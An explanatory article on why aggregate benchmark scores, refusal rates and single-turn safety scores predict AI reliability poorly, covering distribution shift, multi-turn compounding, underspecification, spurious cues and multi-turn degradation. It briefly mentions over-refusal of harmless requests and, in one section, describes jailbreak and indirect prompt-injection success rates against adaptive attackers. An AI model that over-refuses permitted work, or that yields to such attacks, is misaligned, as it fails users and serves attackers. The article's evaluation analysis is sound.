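# Why accuracy, refusal rates and single-turn safety scores predict reliability poorly

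## What accuracy, refusal rates and single-turn scores measure

AI developers and outside evaluators usually judge a system by running it on a prepared set of inputs and counting how often it does the right thing. Most such systems are now large language models, programs that take in a piece of text, called the prompt, and write a response. A test can contain thousands of prompts, but the figure used in a press release or a purchasing decision is often a single percentage, an aggregate score that averages the results over all items in the test.

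People who depend on a system care about its reliability, meaning how consistently it performs across repeated runs and changed conditions. A system can have a high aggregate score and still be unreliable. Much of the reason is arithmetic and doesn't depend on how neural networks work.

### Three percentages

Accuracy is the share of test items a system gets right, but this definition doesn't specify which items matter. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a benchmark, a standard test that many developers share. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. One model's lead over another can be statistically significant on the benchmark but not across that population, because the choice of questions adds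 uncertainty. Neither measure describes how a system will perform when users ask for something unlike the test questions.

Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines to answer. Developers report variants of it, such as the "harmless response rate" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document published with the model. This is the share of harmful prompts to which the model responded without helping with the harm, so safe redirections count as well as refusals. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its chat product, and 99.53% with them. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the figure means little without the rate of over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

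The remaining measure, attack success rate (ASR), is the share of deliberate attack attempts that produce the forbidden output or action. Many developers report its complement, the share resisted. The rate depends on what counts as one attempt, which in a single-turn test is one prompt and one response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with a fixed attack set, a list of hostile prompts that stays the same however the tested model responds.

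### The mix behind the number

All of these percentages have the same structure. Sort the test inputs into types, and

score = sum over types of (share of the test that is of this type × success rate on this type).

The success rates depend on the system. The shares depend on whoever assembled the test.

Suppose a test consists of 95% routine inputs, which model A handles correctly 99% of the time, and 5% unusual ones, which it handles correctly 40% of the time. The score is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40% = 96.05%. Now put the same model in a workplace where 30% of inputs are unusual. Its score there is 81.3%, although nothing about the model has changed. Each extra percentage point of unusual inputs costs it 0.59 of a point. A difference of this sort between the mix of inputs in a test and the mix in use is a distribution shift. It can also reorder systems, as a second invented model shows:

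| | Routine inputs | Unusual inputs | Score with 5% unusual | Score with 30% unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 40% | 96.05% | 81.3% |
| Model B | 97% | 70% | 95.65% | 88.9% |

Model A scores less than half a point higher than the other model on the test, but more than seven points lower in the workplace. Their scores are equal when unusual inputs make up 6.25% of the total, barely more than the share in the test.

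Real leaderboards shift in the same way, though less dramatically. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) recomputed the public results of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, giving each project equal weight. Scores shifted by up to 12.0 points. A submission that had tied for first with 79.2% dropped to 76.8%, and one that had scored 78.8% took first place with 78.0%. The two submissions' margins of error overlap almost completely, so the new ranking is weak evidence that a different system is better. In *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), a comparison of methods for fetching the right instructions for an AI system, reweighting the queries changed which method ranked first, even though the predictions stayed the same.

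A test's mix of tasks can make it harder or easier than ordinary use. OpenAI built its main safety test around conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, so the test is harder than ordinary use, and OpenAI warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a reason to expect a benchmark that covers every subject evenly to be easier. It models tasks as points on a line, with points of knowledge scattered along it and uncertainty greatest in the middle of wide gaps. A benchmark that samples each gap once gives them all equal weight, but users' tasks can fall anywhere on the line, so they land in wide gaps more often. If the points of knowledge are scattered at random, users face twice the average uncertainty that the benchmark measures. The factor of two depends on that assumption,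 but the same effect occurs whenever the larger areas of use are also where the model performs worse.

The obvious remedy is to score subsets of the test items, called slices, separately. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 1.67 points below that of Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to requests about illegal drugs. The test covers 16 policy areas. If they carry equal weight, accounting for more than half of the gap requires a fall of at least 13 points in that one area, which the overall score doesn't show.

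The success rates in the formula are also less solid than they look, because they depend on how success is judged. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web tasks with human expert judgments, Huang found that an automatic checker gave a success rate 8.6 points below the experts' figure, while a language model acting as judge gave one 7.9 points above it. The experts' labels and the model judge's labels also favoured different systems.

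### From a prompt to a conversation

A chat model normally receives the whole conversation so far at every turn, including its own replies, and uses it to write the next reply. A multi-turn test, in which the model replies several times and earlier messages stay in the context, differs from a series of single-turn tests because the model writes part of its own input.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took 2,973 conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced every earlier model reply with a one-word acknowledgement, and had the same model write the final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check whether the shorter input explained the gain, they padded the acknowledgements to the length of the original replies on a smaller subset.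 The gain there was 0.068 with padding and 0.069 without it, so the content of the earlier replies was affecting the scores, though on average not by much.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect on an artificial task. Models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total over many turns, while the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model saw in its own earlier answers, the worse it did at turn 100. Larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so only some models have this weakness.

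Earlier replies may matter even less in ordinary chats. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied logs of real conversations and found that 36.4% of follow-up messages could stand alone. Replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of the next answer unchanged. They also saw errors carry over between replies. For example, a setting from one piece of code wrongly appeared in a later one.

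Conversation length is a separate problem, even if earlier replies have no influence on later ones. Suppose a model fails on 1% of turns and each conversation has 50 turns. If failures are independent, the chance of a conversation without one is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so 39.5% of conversations contain a failure. If all the failures fall in the same 1% of conversations, which fail on every turn, then only 1% of conversations contain any. The share is highest when no conversation has more than one failure, in which case half of all conversations contain one. A per-turn failure rate of 1% is therefore compatible with a per-conversation rate anywhere from 1% to 50%.

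If steps succeed or fail independently, small differences in the per-step success rate become large differences in how many steps a system can complete. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a system that succeeds at 99% of steps, whose chance of getting every step right drops below 50% at 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues give a general formula, in which the chance of completing the whole task falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate per step. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds 0.9 percentage points to the score on a single-step test, but increases the number of steps at which success falls to 50% from 69 to 693.

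Failures may not be independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), an analysis of 23,392 runs by AI agents (language models that take actions through tools such as a browser or a file system), argues that success rates fall faster on long tasks than independence predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If failures were independent, it would have succeeded on about 33% of tasks some four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The averages over all ten models in the study show the opposite. The average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, whereas the same calculation applied to the short-task average gives about 34%. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which tested models in a simulation of waiting before eating, found no common pattern over time. The risk of giving in was nearly flat for some models, peaked in the first minutes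 for others, and for a third group peaked early and rose again near the end.

METR, an independent evaluator, plots how often an agent completes tasks against the time each task takes a human. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this curve cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant during a task. When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the successes at great lengths come mostly from the easier tasks, so the average curve flattens even if the risk within each task is constant. A range of commonly fitted curves are equally consistent with a constant, rising or falling risk. Earlier work had tried to infer the risk from the curve without looking at individual runs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that a constant risk of failure per minute of human work explains the curve, which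 would give each agent a half-life like a radioactive atom's. Ord changed his mind after later fits suggested that the risk declines as a task goes on.

Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information about whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. That suggests concentrated failures, although runs may also agree because they share the same computing environment. Pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, uses this information.

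According to Anthropic's document, Fable 5.1 without the standing instructions gave harmless responses to 99.90% of harmful single-turn requests about child safety, but behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of multi-turn conversations on the subject. Some drop is inevitable, because a whole conversation counts as a failure if it contains one bad reply. But compounding alone explains little of the drop, because at a failure rate of 0.10% per turn, independent failures would need about 174 turns to bring the figure down to 84%. The inputs also differ, since in the multi-turn test a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm.

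### When an attacker picks the input

An average score predicts reliability only if the mix of inputs stays stable, and an attacker has no reason to keep it stable. In the formula above, an attacker puts all the weight on the type of input with the lowest success rate, so the relevant figure for model A is 40% instead of 96.05%. It may be lower still, since the figure for "unusual inputs" is itself an average over easier and harder cases. If one leaked password or usable recipe is enough to cause the damage, correctly refusing the other 9,999 requests doesn't prevent it.

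OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks, averaged over queries, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. These attacks place hostile instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need 19 tries for a better-than-even chance of getting through the older model, and 330 for Astra. That is real progress, but 330 tries is not many for a computer program. These estimates could also be too high or too low, because some attempts may be more likely to succeed than others. If the remaining 0.21% comes from one narrow weakness, random attempts will mostly miss it, while someone who has found it will get through every time.

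OpenAI also reports a worst-case score for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. It measures performance against adaptive attackers, who revise each attempt based on how the system responded to earlier ones. The model succeeds only if it withholds unsafe help in all n attempts the attacker is allowed. The score can't rise as n grows, so it can't be interpreted without knowing n. Even a test with no successful attacks only puts an upper limit on the true rate of successful attacks.

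### Level, ranking and kind of failure

People use test scores to predict at least three things. They may want to know how well a system will perform in use, such as whether one that scored 96% will be right 96% of the time. They may want to know only whether the system with the higher score will also do better in use. Or they may want to know what kind of failure to expect. Evidence for one of these predictions is often mistaken for evidence for another.

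When the inputs to a test change, the ranking of models usually holds up better than their scores do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, do not carry over to other sets of images, but classifiers that do better on ImageNet tend to do better elsewhere. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found the same pattern in tests of language understanding. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports a competition for planning agents in which average scores fell by 11.3 points between the public test and a private one, but the two rankings still correlated. Someone choosing between two products may need only the correct order, even if the scores themselves are wrong.

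This is the best general defence of simple scores, but it holds mainly where the score gaps are wide. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied the composition of a test and found that a model's accuracy moved by an average of about 3 points in English and 5 in Korean, enough to change which models came out ahead in close comparisons. Huang could confirm a stable winner in only 5 of the 45 pairs among the top ten SWE-bench submissions. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 across six quite different agent benchmarks. At the lower end of that range, a ranking on one test is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

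An aggregate score, by design, doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. In an example from NIST, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Results varied more from question to question on the tables, while on the logic problems the models were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Asking several times and taking the majority answer could help with the logic problems, but it would do much less for a table question that a model gets wrong every time.

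## Equal test accuracy, unequal results on new data

### A sepsis alarm outside its developer's data

Hundreds of US hospitals use a tool from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, an organ-damaging reaction to infection. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The tool computes a risk score from each patient's record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

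Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. The sample covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), according to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

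Much of the gap came from a disagreement about what the tool should predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The original model also used antibiotics as an input, so in Epic's test it could get credit for detecting that a doctor had already started treatment. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the US government's and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but it measured performance on a task that is less useful to a hospital.

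*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model's first version. A comparison of nine hospitals, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

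Epic disputed the Michigan study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). In 2022 it released a second version that addressed the methodological criticisms and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, so Epic's figures were a good guide this time. However, all four systems had tuned the model first, so the study didn't measure how well it works without tuning. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, which removed 10% to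 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Even an accurate AUC doesn't show what share of a hospital's alerts will be correct or where to set the alert threshold. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, 20% of flagged patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, even though MetroHealth had the higher AUC (0.92 against 0.85). Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth (1.8% of the encounters studied, against 6.4%), so false alarms made up a larger share of the alerts. The threshold ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get an alarm that performed very differently. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

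### Identical training, different models

A new definition of sepsis or a sicker group of patients would cause problems for any model trained on Epic's original data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that appears even when the data, code and goal stay the same.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the network's starting values. All 50 scored about the same on the usual test. The researchers then tested them on distorted versions of the test photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

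| Test | Average accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The models' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on the usual test. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the models scored below 17.3% or above 22.1%. Small differences on the usual test did little to predict which models these would be, because the correlations with performance on the distorted photographs were all too weak to distinguish from zero.

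D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Suppose an animal's fur texture and its outline almost always point to the same label in that source. A model that uses texture and a model that uses outline will then give the same answers and get the same score. The difference matters only when something like pixelation destroys the texture and leaves the outline. More test photographs from the same source would make the measured score more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two models.

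The paper's simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Data from the first weeks determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak in the first case, and less than 5% in the second. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on the arbitrary starting value of D used by the fitting program.

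Medical systems had the same problem. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, identical except for their random starting values in the last stage of training, varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the usual test. Among 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection of nearly interchangeable genetic markers, performance on British patients had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with performance on non-British patients.

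The ImageNet score is still useful. The seed made little difference on ObjectNet, although scores varied more than chance errors would explain. The researchers also tested BiT, a larger classifier first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. It averaged 86.2% on ImageNet and 55.5% on pixelated photographs, where it beat ResNet-50 by nearly 36 points. BiT outscored ResNet-50 on ImageNet and every other test in the table, so choosing between them by ImageNet score would have identified the better design. Seeds still mattered for BiT, and its scores varied more than ResNet-50's on photographs with altered contrast.

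### Accuracy on the line

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of photographs, ImageNet-V2, by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Models did substantially worse on the new photographs, so the old scores had overstated how well they would do even on data meant to be equivalent. But the models' ranking stayed largely the same, which is better evidence for using the usual test to compare models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared 219 models on both sets and found that the old scores explained 99.6% of the variation in the new ones, after a transformation of both.

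To fit such a line, researchers train many different models on the same data. They score each model twice, once on held-out data from the familiar source and once on the shifted data. They then convert each accuracy with the probit function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The conversion stretches out the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a much larger share of the remaining errors. Finally they fit a straight line:

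probit(accuracy on new data) = a × probit(accuracy on familiar data) + b.

If a = 0.7 and b = 0, the line predicts 81.5% accuracy on new data for a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data. The model's probit on familiar data is 1.28, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives 0.90, which converts back to 81.5%. For a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data, the line predicts 87.5%. The line therefore predicts both the size of the drop and which model will do better. In this example, the better model's lead grows from 5 points to 6.

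But someone has to label the new data and test a range of models on it before anyone can know a and b. Until then, users can't predict a model's accuracy from the line.

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and found that the line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on new data also fit closely for data other than rebuilt tests. It explained 98% of the variation for satellite images taken in later years. For wildlife camera photographs from new places, it explained 88% among models first trained on ImageNet but only 54% among models trained from scratch. When the researchers varied model size, training length or the amount of training data, models moved along the line and rarely away from it.

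They also proved that a line should appear under simple conditions. In their proof, two classes are two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also pushes them in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary, the slope of the line is then close to α/γ. The random push has little effect because a random direction in such a space is almost at right angles to the direction that any given classifier uses. The proof applies only if the push is independent of the models, because someone who knows the models can choose a direction that hurts some of them far more than others.

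The experiment with 50 seeds is consistent with this. Those models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, so any line would predict almost the same result on new data for all of them, and the differences between seeds are scatter around that line. Such scatter changes the ranking mainly where scores are close, as among the top SWE-bench submissions.

### When a cue stops working

Miller and colleagues also reported cases where accuracy on familiar data poorly predicted accuracy on new data. One was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, in which models must detect tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a hospital with different staining and imaging methods. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs.

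The line can even slope downwards if models rely on a cue that helps on familiar data but misleads them elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical dataset in which many X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis. A model trained on these images learned to use the tube as a sign of a collapsed lung.

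Some invented figures show how much damage this can do. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them showing a collapsed lung. A tube is visible in 450 of the 500 collapsed-lung images and in 20 of the others. A model that reports a collapsed lung whenever there is a tube gets 450 + 480 = 930 images right, or 93%. Another model examines the lung itself and gets 85% right. Now take 1,000 X-rays from an emergency department, again half with a collapsed lung, where most patients haven't had treatment yet. Only 25 of the 500 collapsed-lung images show a tube, while the other images are as before. The model that looks for tubes gets 25 + 480 = 505 images right and misses 475 of the 500 collapsed lungs. The model that examines the lung still scores 85%. Other models might use the tube for some images, chosen at random, and the lung for the rest:

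| Share of images judged by the tube | Accuracy on familiar X-rays | Accuracy on emergency X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 25% | 87.0% | 76.4% |
| 50% | 89.0% | 67.8% |
| 100% | 93.0% | 50.5% |

Each point gained on the familiar X-rays comes with a 4.3-point drop on the emergency ones, so the model with the best test score is the worst choice for the emergency department.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that ordinary training can produce this result without anyone programming the rule in. The label depended on an object's shape, but in the training data its colour matched the label 98% of the time. A model trained in the standard way was about 99% accurate, but its accuracy fell to about 14% when the colours were reversed. A model that used only shape scored about 85% with either the original or the reversed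 colours.

Models can use such cues to score well on standard tests without anyone noticing. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports 89.4% accuracy for a small language model on a standard test of this task. The same type of model scored 61.6% when trained on the second sentence alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The wording of the second sentence evidently reveals many of the answers, so a model may earn a good part of its ordinary score without comparing the sentences.

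### Does the line come from the choice of tests?

The line holds on many datasets even though misleading cues are common. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of those datasets don't include the kind of shift that lowers the accuracy of models relying on such cues. In the example above, this would be like testing the models at a second hospital where tubes are just as common. The researchers worked out which shifts expose a model's reliance on a cue and proved that the line disappears under them. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, identifies one such condition: the link between the cue and the label reverses or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues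 checked still showed the line, and they consider those datasets misspecified as tests of robustness to misleading cues.

According to Stanford HAI, researchers should prefer benchmarks without the line. Such benchmarks are useful for finding out whether a model depends on a cue, but less useful for predicting performance in ordinary use. The line held for both the satellite and wildlife images, which came from real changes of time and place, though only loosely for some of the wildlife models. Tests chosen because the line fails on them would make new data look more dangerous than it usually is. The choice of benchmark should depend on whether a cue is likely to fail in the intended use. A radiologist, for example, could have predicted that chest tubes would be rare before treatment.

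The failures may also occur in existing datasets but be hidden by the average. If emergency X-rays made up only 10% of a new hospital's images and the rest resembled the familiar ones, the model that detects tubes would score 88.8% overall, still above the 85% of the model that examines lungs. The lung model would score higher only if emergency images exceeded about 19% of the total.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for hidden groups of new images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to do worse. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new images each model got right. They then used an optimisation program to find the subset where this negative correlation was strongest. For chest X-rays, they trained the models on four collections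 and tested them on a fifth, which had 71,433 images. The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new images was 0.86 over the whole fifth collection, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total.

The trend in three quarters of the data can be the opposite of the overall trend, because a correlation gives the direction of a relationship but not its size. If a better model loses 1 point on 77% of the images and gains 10 points on the remaining 23%, it comes out about 1.5 points ahead. The reversal could therefore affect most patients and still be small for each of them.

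A search through 71,433 images for a bad subset is likely to find one by chance, so the researchers measured the final correlations on models they hadn't used in the search. The reversal was weaker but still present when those models also had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the method wasn't just collecting hard cases. For one dataset of drawings and photographs, the method found a reversal in only 6% of the images.

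These checks make luck an unlikely explanation for the reversals, but the evidence that misleading cues cause them is weaker. For most of the datasets, nobody could say what the selected images had in common. The chest X-rays came with patient records, but even there, one group of lung-lining conditions was only modestly more common in the subset (68%) than overall (61%).

Publicity for the study went further than its results. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the model that is best on average could be the worst for "6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. But a correlation of −0.3 is a mild tendency across hundreds or thousands of models, so the best model on average needn't be the worst on those subsets.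 Salaudeen and colleagues also became more cautious, calling the line "often" a product of averaging in an earlier version of the paper but writing that it "can be" in the published abstract.

The researchers also tested general-purpose models that handle both images and text, without training them on these datasets. On the subsets where the correlations had reversed for the other models, the correlations for these models were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers don't take this as evidence of robustness, because the models may already have seen the images, or both sets may be equally unlike their training data. Still, a subset that misleads models trained on one hospital's X-rays may not mislead a model trained on different data.

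Language models can also rely on misleading cues. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that flag malicious prompts, which developers use to filter what reaches a chatbot. For a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, accuracy was 8.4 points lower on datasets left out of its training. The cues that identify a prompt's dataset overlap with those that mark it as malicious, so it is difficult to remove only the misleading ones. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, although the researchers didn't tune them exhaustively.

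Two familiar tests can also give opposite predictions about the same models. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) compared 11 ways of training a model to solve mathematics problems that include images. Accuracy on the hardest set of familiar problems had a rank correlation of +0.89 with accuracy on a different benchmark, DynaMath. The correlation was −0.74 for another set of familiar problems, which the project had used since its first round to check general ability. The researchers had to withdraw three interim conclusions because variants that did better on this check tended to do worse on DynaMath. Neither correlation is likely to be due to chance, but 11 variants from one project can't establish how often familiar tests disagree in this way.

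## The same task given all at once or over several turns

A model's score on a task can also fall when a user supplies the same facts a few at a time instead of all at once. Most benchmarks for language models use complete instructions, but people often open a chat with a vague request and fill in the details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving models the same problems all at once and over several turns.

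### One problem in five pieces

The paper's main example is a school arithmetic problem about how long it takes Jay to have 60 snowballs ready for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

The researchers split this problem into five pieces. The first is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four add the fight with his sister, the rate of 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. If a model answers as soon as it has the rate and the target, its answer will be three hours, which it will have to abandon when the melting is mentioned.

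A language model split each problem into pieces and reworded them so that each made sense by itself. The first piece always states the goal, and the rest can come in any order. To check that no information was lost, the researchers ran each problem ten times in its original form, ten times with the pieces in a single list, and ten times with that list shuffled. They dropped any problem whose score with either list was below 80% of its score in the original form, then reviewed and edited the rest by hand.

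In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. It had access to every piece and the conversation so far, and in each turn it revealed at most one piece, chosen to fit the tested model's last reply. If that reply included a question about how fast Jay works, for example, the simulated user could provide the answer. The tested model got no warning that the request was incomplete. Whenever a reply contained a full answer, the software extracted and scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out, and the best score counted. The tested model therefore had several chances in a conversation but only one with the full instruction, so the scoring favoured the conversations.

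The experiment covered 600 instructions from six kinds of task. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, the instruction split into pieces and given as one list, and the same pieces given one per turn. That made more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The list was a control. If the rewording had made the problems harder, scores would have fallen there too.

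### How far the scores fell

Averaging the paper's results over the models gives these scores out of 100:

| Task | Full instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Writing database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Choosing commands for other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School arithmetic | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions for tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
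| Summaries of documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Models given the list kept 95.1% of their original score on average, partly because the researchers had already dropped problems on which models did badly with the list. But the conversations used the same problems and pieces, so the rewording can't explain why models scored so much lower in them than with the list. Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task.

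The preprint gives the average drop as 39% in its abstract and 35% in its first figure. The version published in 2026 gives 39% in both places, and the losses in its results table average 39.0% across the 15 models. Both versions also describe the result as a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative drop of only 28%. The 90% and 65% figures fit the stronger models on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers better than they fit the whole experiment. For example, GPT-4.1 averaged 94% on those tasks with the full instruction and 63% over several turns.

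A high score on full instructions did not protect a model from a large drop in conversation. GPT-4.1 kept 61.8% of its score in conversation, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and weaker model, kept 62.5%. Reasoning at length before answering did not help either, although it had protected models in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64.1% and 60.8%.

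The ranking of models changed much less than their scores. For the 13 models that attempted all six tasks, average scores with full instructions and in conversation have a rank correlation of about 0.95, so the full-instruction scores were a fairly good guide to which of these models would do best in conversation. The exceptions are tasks on which many models score close to 100, as with the image classifiers that had equal test accuracy. On choosing software commands, Command A fell from 98.5 with full instructions to 72.0 in conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3.

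Spreading a task over several turns doesn't by itself cause the drop. When Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, the scores didn't fall, presumably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one. In the snowball problem, by contrast, the last piece changes the whole answer. The researchers also split 31 complex instructions into two to eight pieces, and two pieces were enough to cause a large drop.

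### Best case and spread

An average can fall because a model can no longer solve some problems at all, or because it solves the same problems less consistently. Laban and colleagues separate the two with measures that they compute over the ten runs of each instruction and then average over instructions. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which describes a model's best runs. They define unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, or roughly between the best and worst runs.

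The paper illustrates the difference with ten imaginary instructions. In each of these cases the score is either 0 or 100:

| Result of ten runs per instruction | Average | Best case | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine instructions always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Six always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Nine solved in six or seven runs out of ten, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

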